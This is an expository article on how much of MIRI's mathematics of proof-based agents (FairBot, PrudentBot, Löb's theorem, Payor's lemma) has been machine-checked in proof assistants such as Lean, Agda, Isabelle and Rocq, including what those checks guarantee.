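# How much of MIRI's work on proof-based agents has been machine-checked

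## Proof-based agents and what counts as machine-checked

A proof-based agent is a program that chooses its action by searching for formal proofs about what it or another program will do. Between about 2013 and 2016, researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, proved theorems about such agents. Some theorems concern programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code, and others concern an agent deciding whether it can trust a successor that reasons as it does. The researchers wrote their proofs for human readers. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof mechanically, have since become capable enough to handle these proofs, and by December 2026 researchers had checked some of them with one.

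The cooperation results grew out of a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, which introduced the agent now called FairBot. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that it cooperates with itself. At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, six researchers built a general theory around the idea, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) set it out in full in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their motive came from decision theory. Anatol Rapoport had argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate even if they meet only once. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality", but the argument stayed controversial. In the forum post announcing the preprint, also titled *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, LaVictoire was pleased that two agents could now cooperate by reasoning about each other, without being clones. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues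 are more reserved in the paper. They present the theorems as evidence that a more advanced decision theory is possible, and say that the theorems do not show it to be practical.

The main results of the programme are these:

- FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it proves that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates with itself.
- PrudentBot, a stricter agent, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against a program that always cooperates, and never cooperates with a program that defects against it.
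- Two copies of FairBot that examine only proofs of at most k symbols still cooperate if k is large enough, by Andrew Critch's parametric bounded Löb theorem.
- For other pairs of agents with limited proof searches, researchers have proved some outcomes and only conjectured others.
- An agent with a consistent theory cannot prove, in that theory, the general reliability of a successor that reasons in the same theory (the Löbian obstacle).
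- Several proposals for Vingean reflection, which means reasoning about a successor's reliability without predicting its particular actions, weaken or avoid that obstacle.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets, say, 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, so standard game theory predicts mutual defection in a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

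The game changes if each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before returning C or D. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program for this setting that cooperates if and only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. (A program can contain a description of its own text by a standard trick called quining.) Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. Two copies of it cooperate, and no opponent can take advantage of it. Moshe Tennenholtz later defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one, and two CliqueBots form such a pair. But Critch (2016), who calls the same program IsMeBot in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that changing a single comment in the opponent's code makes it defect.

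FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, instead of running the opponent's program to see what it does. If two agents each ran the other's program, each simulation would contain another and neither would end. A proof can establish what a program returns without anyone running it, even if the program is written in a different style or language. Barasz and colleagues call an agent X *unexploitable* if there is no agent Y such that X cooperates with Y while Y defects against X. FairBot is unexploitable as long as its proof system proves only true things, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other agent will too. It is much less obvious whether FairBot ever finds such a proof when it faces another FairBot, a question that Löb's theorem helps answer.

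The "agents" in the paper's theorems are formulas of arithmetic with one free variable, and an agent's "source code" is the number that encodes its formula. X cooperates with Y if the formula X becomes a true sentence when Y's number replaces the variable. The authors chose this setting because proofs about real programs that call on each other are untidy and depend on delicate bounds on proof length. They call the change a "bait-and-switch" and justify it by saying that logicians know bounded versions of the tools. Machine-checking a theorem about the formulas therefore does not yet establish the corresponding result for programs that halt.

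### Peano Arithmetic, the box and Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms give the basic properties of 0, 1, addition, multiplication and order. They also include induction for every formula φ, which means that if φ holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. The notation PA ⊢ φ means that φ can be proved from these axioms.

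PA's formulas are about numbers, but numbers can encode formulas. Kurt Gödel assigned each formula a number, now called its Gödel number. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, so it can be encoded as a number too. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, and there is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) that is true exactly when p encodes a correct PA proof of the formula with number x. The sentence "there is a p such that Proof(p, x)", with x the Gödel number of φ, expresses that φ is provable in PA. Logicians abbreviate it □φ, read "box φ".

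PA ⊢ φ and □φ are easy to confuse. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that PA ⊢ φ is a claim about PA made from outside it, whereas □φ is a sentence that PA can use in its own proofs. An example from Barasz and colleagues illustrates the difference. PA proves that DefectBot, the agent that always defects, defects, but it does not prove the sentence "there is no PA proof that DefectBot cooperates". If it did, PA would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent theory of this kind. The stronger theory PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, does prove the sentence.

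Most reasoning with the box needs only three facts about it, which Martin Löb isolated. They are the derivability conditions:

- D1: if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- D2: PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because PA can verify any particular proof by calculation. D2 holds because PA proves that a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can be combined into a proof of ψ. D3, also called inner necessitation, is D1 stated inside the theory, so PA has to prove that if a proof of φ exists, PA can verify it. D3 usually takes the most work to establish.

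Löb used these conditions to answer a question that Leon Henkin had posed in 1952, about sentences that assert their own provability. His theorem says:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it already proves φ, even though the implication is true for every φ because everything PA proves about the numbers is true. When φ is a contradiction, the theorem is the second incompleteness theorem. PA also proves a formalized version, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

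Formulas of Gödel–Löb logic (GL) contain propositional letters, the usual connectives and □, but no numbers or quantifiers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the axioms of GL are all propositional tautologies, the scheme □(A → B) → (□A → □B) and Löb's principle □(□A → A) → □A. Its two rules infer B from A and A → B, and □A from A. If arithmetical sentences replace the letters and PA's provability predicate replaces the box, every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA, because each axiom does and each rule leads from theorems of PA to theorems of PA. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, showing that if a formula is not a theorem of GL, some choice of arithmetical sentences for its letters turns it into a sentence that PA does not prove.

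An algorithm can decide whether GL proves a given formula, which is impossible for PA. This made a computer useful at the 2013 workshop. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes how agents defined by GL formulas treat one another, and the group used it to find PrudentBot and as an additional check on the paper's results.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

An answer computed by a program is only as reliable as the program's code. A proof assistant reduces the amount of code that has to be correct. In Lean, the system used in the recent work on provability, a user may build a proof with elaborate automation, but the automation must produce a complete proof object, which a small program called the kernel checks step by step. According to Lean's documentation, a bug in the automation does not threaten soundness, because the kernel will reject a bad proof wherever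 it came from.

The kernel checks a proof relative to the axioms it uses. Lean has three standard axioms that mathematicians rely on routinely. Users can add others, but a theorem that relies on them is only as trustworthy as they are. Users can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step, which Lean implements as an axiom that can prove anything. The editor marks a theorem as successful even if an earlier lemma still contains a "sorry", so Lean's manual recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems.

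That command does not list assumptions that enter a theorem as hypotheses of its statement, because they are not axioms. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), a record of discussions among Lean's users, Yakov Pechersky gives the example of a lemma that takes "1 = 2" as a hypothesis and concludes "3 = 4". Lean accepts it and reports no axioms, correctly, since the implication is valid. A reader has to examine the statement to notice that the lemma establishes nothing about 3 and 4. Levine mentions a related failure, in which a formal proof is correct but proves something weaker than the mathematician intended.

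A checked proof's *trusted base* is the set of definitions, axioms and software that a reader must accept for the proof to mean what people say it means. It includes the kernel, and kernels have bugs. On 28 July 2026 the release notes of Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept any statement, including a contradiction. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in his *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* that the bug was in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory, and that nobody could reach it without bypassing Lean's normal front end. A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had exploited it. The disproof's files also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug there. An honest proof about FairBot is unlikely to trigger this sort of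 bug, but the Lean manual's advice on how strictly to check proofs groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes an ongoing effort to verify a checker for Lean in Lean, which has already uncovered one soundness bug.

### Four levels of verification

A small statement from the FairBot proof shows the range of things that "verified" can mean. For any sentences A and B,

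PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).

PA proves that if a conjunction is provable, then so are both halves. Barasz and colleagues mark this step "tautology". Strictly, it is not one, because propositional logic alone has no rules for the box, but the missing argument is short. PA proves the tautology (A ∧ B) → A, so PA ⊢ □((A ∧ B) → A) by D1, and therefore PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → □A by D2. The same argument works for B.

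| Level | What someone has done | The sample statement at this level | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper-only | Written a proof for human readers | The argument just given | The care of its author and readers |
| Solver-computed | Obtained the answer from an ordinary, unverified program | A program that decides GL reports that the corresponding formula is a theorem | The program, and the paper proof that theorems of GL carry over to PA |
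| Checked conditionally | Had a kernel accept a proof that leaves a substantial mathematical assumption unproved | A Lean proof for any box that satisfies D1 and D2 by hypothesis | The trusted base, and the claim that PA's own box satisfies D1 and D2 |
| Checked unconditionally | Had a kernel accept a proof with no such assumption | A Lean development that defines PA and its box, proves D1 and D2 for them, and then derives the statement | The trusted base |

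A result counts as "conditionally" machine-checked when the formal version assumes something that the original presents as established fact, such as the derivability conditions for PA. Applying this label takes some judgement, because almost every theorem has hypotheses. A theorem about all consistent theories is not conditional merely because it mentions consistency.

### Two meanings of "Löb's theorem is checked"

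*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) involves both kinds of checking. Because their subject is formal proof, Saitou and Noguchi use "formalize" only for expressing mathematics inside a logical theory such as PA, and "mechanize" for verifying it with a proof assistant. PA is an object of study in their Lean development, so "PA ⊢ φ" is a statement in Lean, while □φ is a sentence of PA as defined in Lean.

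They first prove an abstract form of Löb's theorem. It assumes a theory, a predicate that satisfies the derivability conditions D1, D2 and D3, and a way of constructing the self-referential sentences that the proof needs. Löb's theorem follows from these assumptions by a short symbolic manipulation. The kernel accepts the proof, and the list of axioms contains nothing suspicious, because the derivability conditions are hypotheses of the theorem rather than axioms. At this point Lean has verified that Löb's theorem holds for any predicate that meets these assumptions, but not that PA has such a predicate.

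To settle it, Saitou and Noguchi had to construct the predicate and prove the conditions for it. This meant encoding terms, formulas and proofs as numbers, and showing that a weak part of PA, called IΣ₁, can prove the properties of these codes. IΣ₁ allows induction only for formulas that, roughly, assert the existence of a number with some mechanically checkable property. Writing out derivations in IΣ₁ symbol by symbol would hardly have been practical, so they reasoned about an arbitrary structure that satisfies its axioms. They then recovered the derivations using the completeness theorem of first-order logic, which says that whatever holds in every such structure is provable from the axioms. They encoded finite sets through binary digits, counting x as a member of y if the x-th binary digit of y is 1. Even this required proving that exponentiation is definable from addition and multiplication.

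The concrete theorem follows directly from the abstract one, given D1, D2, D3 and the self-referential sentences. It holds for every theory that contains IΣ₁ and whose set of axioms is definable in arithmetic by a suitably simple formula. A separate checked result shows that PA's axioms meet this requirement. Löb's theorem for PA, the version that FairBot needs, is therefore checked unconditionally, and so is its formalized counterpart.

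That was a recent achievement. Machine-checking of Gödel's theorems began with Natarajan Shankar in 1986, but Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier development that carries everything out within arithmetic. Russell O'Connor's development took several facts needed for the second theorem as axioms. Lawrence Paulson's used a theory of finite sets instead of arithmetic. Janis Bailitis built on Paulson's work to check a proof of Löb's theorem, and also checked one in the proof assistant Rocq. Andrei Popescu and Dmitriy Traytel worked with abstract provability conditions. Saitou and Noguchi's own proofs of both incompleteness theorems were first free of "sorry" on 4 September 2024, and their proof of Solovay's theorem on 6 April 2025. They wrote all three proofs without AI-generated code.

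The logical foundation for the MIRI results is now well established, but each result about agents has to be checked separately. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have machine-checked Löbian cooperation in Lean 4. Such a proof could build on a concrete provability predicate for PA, or it could assume a box operator with the required properties. A reader has to look at its hypotheses to know which.

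## FairBot and Löb's theorem

Let F be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. When it plays against a copy of itself, F is therefore equivalent to □F, which makes F the kind of sentence Henkin asked about. This equivalence alone does not decide the match, and Barasz and colleagues note that both cooperation and defection seem philosophically consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F, so FairBot cooperates.

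### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof needs a sentence that refers to its own provability, which the diagonal lemma supplies. For every formula ψ(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence G such that PA ⊢ G ↔ ψ(⌜G⌝), where ⌜G⌝ is the numeral for G's Gödel number. The construction uses an operation that takes a formula with one free variable and substitutes the formula's own number for that variable. This operation is definable in PA, so some formula β(x) means "ψ holds of the result of applying the operation to x". Applying the operation to β gives the sentence β(⌜β⌝), which means that ψ holds of the result of applying the operation to β. That result is β(⌜β⌝) itself, so β(⌜β⌝) is the required G.

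*Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq* (Bailitis 2024) presents Löb's 1955 argument in almost its original order. The argument starts from the assumption that PA ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. PA ⊢ G ↔ (□G → φ), by the diagonal lemma for the formula "if x is provable, then φ".
2. PA ⊢ □(G → (□G → φ)), by D1 and the left-to-right half of step 1.
3. PA ⊢ □G → □(□G → φ), by D2.
4. PA ⊢ □(□G → φ) → (□□G → □φ), by D2 again.
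5. PA ⊢ □G → (□□G → □φ), from steps 3 and 4.
6. PA ⊢ □G → □φ, because D3 gives □□G whenever □G holds.
7. PA ⊢ □G → φ, from step 6 and the assumption.
8. PA ⊢ G, from step 7 and the right-to-left half of step 1.
9. PA ⊢ □G, by D1.
10. PA ⊢ φ, from steps 7 and 9.

The assumption enters only at step 7. *Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) explains the sentence G by comparing it with a paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If that sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists. But this is exactly what the sentence asserts, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. The argument fails because, as Alfred Tarski proved, a language of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences. It can define provability, but with "provable" in place of "true", the argument needs the extra premise that if φ is provable then φ holds, which is the assumption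 of Löb's theorem.

The formalized version, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, takes a few more lines. Steps 1 to 6 do not use the assumption. Step 6 gives PA ⊢ (□φ → φ) → (□G → φ), so PA ⊢ (□φ → φ) → G by step 1. D1 and D2 then give PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □G, and PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ follows by step 6.

### Cooperation between FairBots

FairBot's formula refers to FairBot itself, and a version of the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a formula exists. By definition, PA proves that FairBot cooperates with any agent Y if and only if □[Y cooperates with FairBot]. Let F be the statement that FairBot cooperates with itself. When Y is FairBot, one half of the equivalence is □F → F, so Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ F. This proof, due to Slepnev, does not require anyone to trust PA, because FairBot cooperates with itself whenever PA proves F.

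The outcome depends on which action FairBot needs a proof for. If an agent instead defects when PA proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, then two copies of it defect against each other. This follows from the same argument, applied to the sentence "this agent defects against itself".

Both players in Slepnev's proof are the same agent. Barasz and colleagues call this a "tidy logical accident", so they also give a proof for two FairBots that may have been written separately. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

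1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A, by the definitions of the two agents.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from step 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), by D1 and D2.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from steps 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

The agents can be written in different programming languages, as long as PA can prove the two implications in step 1. They can also search for proofs in different theories. Suppose that FairBot₁ uses a theory T₁ and FairBot₂ a theory T₂, and that PA can prove that T₁ and T₂ each prove everything PA does. If PA proves B, then T₁ proves B, so FairBot₁ cooperates. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA ⊢ □B → A, where the box still stands for provability in PA. The other implication follows in the same way, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two theories may contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA+1, which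 has the axiom that PA is consistent, cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

### Why FairBot is unexploitable

FairBot cooperates with an agent Y only if PA proves that Y cooperates with it, so no agent can exploit FairBot if PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. Consistency alone is not enough. Let T be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is T, by the second incompleteness theorem. Now let Y be an agent that ignores its opponent and cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction. T proves that Y cooperates, directly from the extra axiom. A FairBot that searches for proofs in T therefore cooperates with Y while Y defects, so it is exploitable even though it can cooperate with a differently built FairBot.

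The consistency of PA is enough against an ordinary program that halts. If such a program defected, PA could prove that it defects by verifying its computation step by step, so PA would be inconsistent if it also proved that the program cooperates. But the agents in the theorem are formulas of arithmetic, and some of them, including FairBot, depend on whether an unlimited search ever finds a proof. The theorem needs a stronger assumption than consistency for these agents.

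PA cannot prove that FairBot is unexploitable, even by DefectBot. To do so, it would have to prove that there is no PA proof that DefectBot cooperates, which would prove PA's own consistency. Anyone who relies on FairBot's safety is therefore assuming something about PA that PA does not prove.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a close relative of Löb's theorem with an easier proof. Payor's lemma is that if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

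1. PA ⊢ x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. PA ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), by D1 and D2.
3. PA ⊢ □x → x, from step 2 and the assumption.
4. PA ⊢ □(□x → x), by D1.
5. PA ⊢ x, from step 4 and the assumption.

The proof needs neither the diagonal lemma nor D3, the two ingredients of Löb's theorem that are hardest to formalize, but Payor's assumption is harder to meet than Löb's. Step 3 shows that any sentence satisfying Payor's assumption also satisfies Löb's. The converse also holds in PA, but the obvious proof uses the formalized version of Löb's theorem to get from □(□x → x) to □x. FairBot's definition supplies Löb's assumption directly, so Payor's lemma does not replace Löb's theorem in the proofs about FairBot.

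Payor's lemma applies directly to slightly different agents. Let x be the sentence "both agents cooperate", and let each agent cooperate exactly when PA proves □x → x. Together, the two definitions give PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, and Payor's lemma then gives PA ⊢ x. Showing that such agents exist still requires the diagonal lemma or quining, because each definition mentions a sentence about both agents, but the proof that they cooperate needs neither.

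### Löb's theorem in proof assistants

The theorem about FairBot requires □ to satisfy D1, D2 and D3, and a formula can pick out exactly the provable sentences without doing so. Bailitis describes a construction by the logician Andrzej Mostowski that takes a standard formula for "w is a proof of x" and adds the condition that x is not the code of a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the modified formula picks out the same provable sentences as before. But PA trivially proves that the modified formula never holds of a contradiction, so the second incompleteness theorem fails for it, and so does Löb's theorem. The modified formula violates D2, since proofs of φ and of "φ implies a contradiction" no longer combine into a proof of a contradiction. Georg Kreisel had shown in 1953 that the answer to Henkin's question depends on the choice of predicate. A FairBot that expressed its proof search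 with an unsuitable formula might therefore fail to cooperate with itself, even though it searched for proofs of the same theorems.

The usual proof of D3 establishes φ → □φ for every sentence φ that asserts the existence of a number with a mechanically checkable property. D3 is a special case because □φ has this form. An induction on the structure of such sentences has to pass through formulas with free variables, for which the claim can be false as it stands. The proof therefore needs a second way of coding formulas that leaves their variables open, and a function inside the theory that turns each value into its code.

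Paulson did this in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL in 2015, as part of his proof of the second incompleteness theorem, and was the first to verify all three conditions for a concrete provability predicate. According to Bailitis, Paulson described a crucial part of George Boolos's textbook account of the coding as "quite wrong". Paulson worked in a theory of the hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose members, members' members and so on are also finite sets. This theory is as strong as PA, but codes of formulas are easier to define in it.

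*Löb's Theorem* (Bailitis, 2024) adds a proof of the theorem, which Paulson did not derive, in about 100 lines, most of which follow the ten steps above. It takes the derivability conditions from results that Paulson had already proved, so Löb's theorem is checked unconditionally for the theory of finite sets. Earlier, *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, by Popescu and Traytel, had improved Paulson's proof of the second incompleteness theorem by assuming only that the theory is consistent, where Paulson had assumed that it is sound.

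Bailitis's work on arithmetic in Coq, since renamed Rocq, includes a proof of Löb's theorem that assumes D1, D2 and D3. The proof also assumes Church's thesis, an axiom that arithmetic can represent every function on the natural numbers that Coq can define. The axiom yields the diagonal lemma and a predicate that picks out the provable sentences, but Mostowski's construction shows that such a predicate need not satisfy the derivability conditions. Bailitis therefore defined a more concrete one. A proof is a list of formulas, so he extended PA with symbols and axioms for list operations, such as joining two lists. He verified D1 and D2 for the resulting predicate, with D2 alone taking about 400 lines, but left D3 open. In June 2025, *Löb’s Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster) still listed D3 as future work, so the Coq proof of Löb's theorem was checked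 only conditionally at that date.

Popescu and Traytel's own proofs are deliberately conditional. They leave the logic partly unspecified and identify the assumptions each theorem needs. They require substitution to obey certain laws, but don't even define it. The current version of their Isabelle development, *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* (2026), has chapters on Löb's theorem and the self-referential formulas used to prove it.

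This approach exposed a mistake in a proof by Robert Jeroslow, which logicians often cite as showing that the second incompleteness theorem does not need D2. Popescu and Traytel found that the proof treats two sentences as identical because PA can prove them equivalent, although they have different Gödel numbers. One of their repairs restores a weak form of D2, which lets the theory prove that, when two sentences are provably equivalent, one is provable if and only if the other is. FairBot relies on the same principle when it treats two differently written opponents alike.

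Saitou and Noguchi gave the unconditional proof for PA itself, in Lean. It is part of their library, *Foundation*, so someone checking a result about FairBot could import it without having to prove D3 again.

### The Agda development of 2016

Long before the Lean proof, Gross and colleagues combined Löb's theorem and the Prisoner's Dilemma in one Agda development. One of those colleagues, Fallenstein, also co-wrote the paper that introduced PrudentBot. Agda is a programming language and proof assistant in which a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type. A proof of the implication A → B is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

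Gross and colleagues use syntax trees instead of Gödel numbers. They define the types and terms of a small language as data in Agda, so that only well-typed terms can be built. □T is then the type of all terms of type T, or in logical terms, all proofs of T. The small language also has its own symbol for □T, so its terms can refer to terms of the same language. A program of type □T → T would be an interpreter, since it would take the code of a program and run it. If Löb's theorem holds for a language in which every program halts, that language cannot contain a general interpreter for itself.

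The theory is therefore a fragment of type theory that the researchers designed, not PA. They treat Löb's theorem in three ways, each with weaker assumptions than the last.

In the simplest version, the language has only function types and the box, and Löb's theorem is its only rule for building terms. A function translates each type of the language into an Agda type and each term into an Agda program of that type. The language and its translation take twelve lines. The authors show that Löb's theorem is safe to add as a rule, though they admit that including it this way may look like proving nothing. If a language has a translation that explains each of its rules without reference to the full list of rules, then adding the theorem cannot make the language inconsistent.

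The second version, of about a hundred lines, derives the theorem. Its language has a built-in constructor for quines, which serves as the diagonal lemma. For any property, the constructor supplies a type equivalent to the statement that the property holds of that type's own syntax tree. The derivation follows Löb's argument closely. The conditions D1, D2 and D3 all have counterparts among the language's rules. The rule for D1, for example, turns a term into a quotation of that term. Paulson had to prove the conditions for a predicate built from set theory, but Gross and colleagues could stipulate them and then show that the language was consistent by translating it into Agda.

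In the third version, Gross and colleagues replace the quine constructor with a function that adds one level of quotation to a piece of syntax. This raises a difficulty that Gödel numbers avoid. A quine contains a template with a hole that the template itself must fit into, so the template's type would have to contain itself and go on forever. They solve this by packaging the template with a description of its type and unpacking it only when needed. They assume the quotation function and leave its construction to later work.

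The Prisoner's Dilemma appears as a "digression" in the paper. Each bot takes two inputs, its own source code and its opponent's, and returns a proposition that is true if and only if the bot cooperates. DefectBot returns a contradiction and CooperateBot returns a trivial truth. Agda checks that DefectBot never cooperates and CooperateBot always does. FairBot returns the proposition that its opponent provably cooperates with it. None of these bots searches for proofs, so they are closer to the formulas of Barasz and colleagues than to runnable programs.

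The proof that this FairBot cooperates with itself is left as an exercise for the reader. An appendix proves a related theorem in a different and simpler language, where Löb's theorem is again a built-in rule:

if □(□A → B) and □(□B → A), then □(A ∧ B).

Gross and colleagues prove A and B separately. The proof of A starts from □A. D3 gives □□A, the first assumption together with D2 gives □B, and the second assumption gives A. The language therefore proves □A → A, and Löb's theorem gives A. The proof of B is the same with the letters exchanged. The appendix proves this cooperation theorem in a simpler language that cannot express a general type of bots, so A and B are arbitrary propositions, and the definitions of the two FairBots appear only as the two assumptions. The main text defines FairBot but does not prove that it cooperates with itself.

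### Code that type-checks and is still wrong

A type checker can confirm that a program has its declared type, but not that the type expresses Löb's theorem. Programmers who tried to write the proof as ordinary code have run into this problem in more than one way.

One version in Haskell uses the type constructor `Theorem` for ⊢ and `Provable` for □. It declares the derivability conditions and the one self-referential sentence that the proof needs with the right types, but sets their values to `undefined`, since only the types matter. The program compiles, which shows that the conclusion follows from those declarations, provided that no step of the proof is a disguised infinite loop. A reader has to check this separately, because Haskell accepts programs that run forever, and such a program can have any type, including that of a false proposition.

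An attempt to write the same proof in Agda, which rules out infinite loops, went wrong for another reason. The first version defined □ so that A → □A and □A → A both held for every A, which erases the difference between A and its provability. A revised version dropped the second implication but kept the first as a postulate. This postulate is stronger than D1, under which □A is provable if A has been proved without any assumptions. The postulate also lets someone conclude □A after merely assuming A.

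The mistake matters because, as Bailitis notes, if a theory like PA proved φ → □φ for every sentence φ, it would also prove its own inconsistency. There is a sentence G with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA also proved G → □G, then G would imply both □G and its negation, so PA would prove ¬G. PA would then prove □G by the equivalence and □¬G by D1. By D2, it would therefore prove that PA proves a contradiction. Löb's theorem does follow from the postulate, and the code type-checks, but the code is no longer about provability in PA.

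Gross and colleagues explicitly guard against this error in their appendix by using a language in which the box records the assumptions a proof uses. Quoting a proof of A from some assumptions yields the statement that A is provable from those assumptions, not that A is provable without them.

### How far FairBot has been checked

FairBot's cooperation with itself has been proved on paper, both for one FairBot and for two. The program by Barasz and Herreshoff also confirms the result by evaluating formulas of GL. The appendix by Gross and colleagues adds a conditional check. To apply it to PA, a reader has to supply Löb's theorem and the two implications that define the agents, and accept that a small typed language reflects PA's reasoning about its own proofs.

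Checking the cooperation theorem unconditionally for PA requires defining FairBot as a formula, proving that PA proves the two implications, and applying Löb's theorem. *Foundation* already provides Löb's theorem, by far the most laborious part. Whether the Lean library of modal agents by Duclaux and colleagues proves the cooperation theorem unconditionally for PA depends on how it defines its box operator.

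The solver does not show that FairBot is unexploitable, because it computes the outcome of one match at a time and the claim covers every possible opponent. The Agda paper does not prove the claim for its FairBot either. The missing step, soundness, would be easy to prove in Agda, because the translation that shows the language to be consistent also turns every proof of a proposition into evidence that the proposition holds. For PA, the soundness proof would need a stronger theory, and Lean's logic is strong enough.

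## PrudentBot and the solver programs

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, although it would earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They suspect that anyone who sees it as generosity is thinking of CooperateBot as a person, and they respond with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but this is very unlikely. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot, but nobody feels obliged to spread the cold in return for the virus not mutating.

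PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot but cooperates with FairBot and with itself. A computer program can work out the outcomes of these matches and of any other match between agents of the same general type.

### PrudentBot's two checks

Write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y", and shorten CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot to CB, DB, FB and PB in formulas. Just as PA+1 adds the consistency of PA to PA's axioms, PA+2 adds the consistency of PA+1, and so on. PrudentBot cooperates with X if both of these proofs exist, and otherwise defects:

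- a proof in PA that X cooperates with PrudentBot (the cooperation check)
- a proof in PA+1 that X defects against DefectBot (the DefectBot check)

Like FairBot, PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, so no agent can exploit it if PA is sound. PrudentBot also checks how the opponent plays against DefectBot, which excludes opponents that would cooperate with anyone.

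Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction, so that ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. PA+1 proves a sentence φ exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ. The definition therefore needs no second provability predicate for PA+1:

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

The match against FairBot reduces to the earlier argument about two FairBots.

1. PA ⊢ FB(DB) → □⊥. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, and PA also proves that it defects.
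2. PA ⊢ □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB)), from step 1 by D1.
3. PA ⊢ PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB), because step 2 settles the DefectBot check.
4. PA ⊢ FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB), by the definition of FairBot.
5. PA ⊢ PB(FB) ∧ FB(PB), by Löb's theorem, as for two FairBots.

PrudentBot also cooperates with DefectBot only if PA is inconsistent, so the DefectBot check succeeds when PrudentBot plays a copy of itself. This leaves PB(PB) ↔ □PB(PB), and Löb's theorem implies that the two cooperate.

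CooperateBot passes PrudentBot's cooperation check. But it cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 could prove that it defects against DefectBot only if PA+1 were inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot. PA+2 proves this, but PA+1 cannot, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

PrudentBot's check that its opponent defects against DefectBot has to use a theory stronger than PA. The statement that FairBot defects against DefectBot is equivalent to PA's consistency, so PA does not prove it. If PrudentBot looked for this proof in PA, it would defect against FairBot, and for the same reason against itself. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes the general difficulty. If the opponent searches for proofs, showing that it defects against DefectBot requires showing that a search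 in PA fails, which PA cannot do without assuming its own consistency. A bounded PrudentBot has no stronger theory to use, so it can only run a longer search.

### Modal agents and rank

FairBot and PrudentBot both belong to the class of *modal agents*. An agent X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank below k and a formula φ of GL such that, for every agent Z,

PA ⊢ X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

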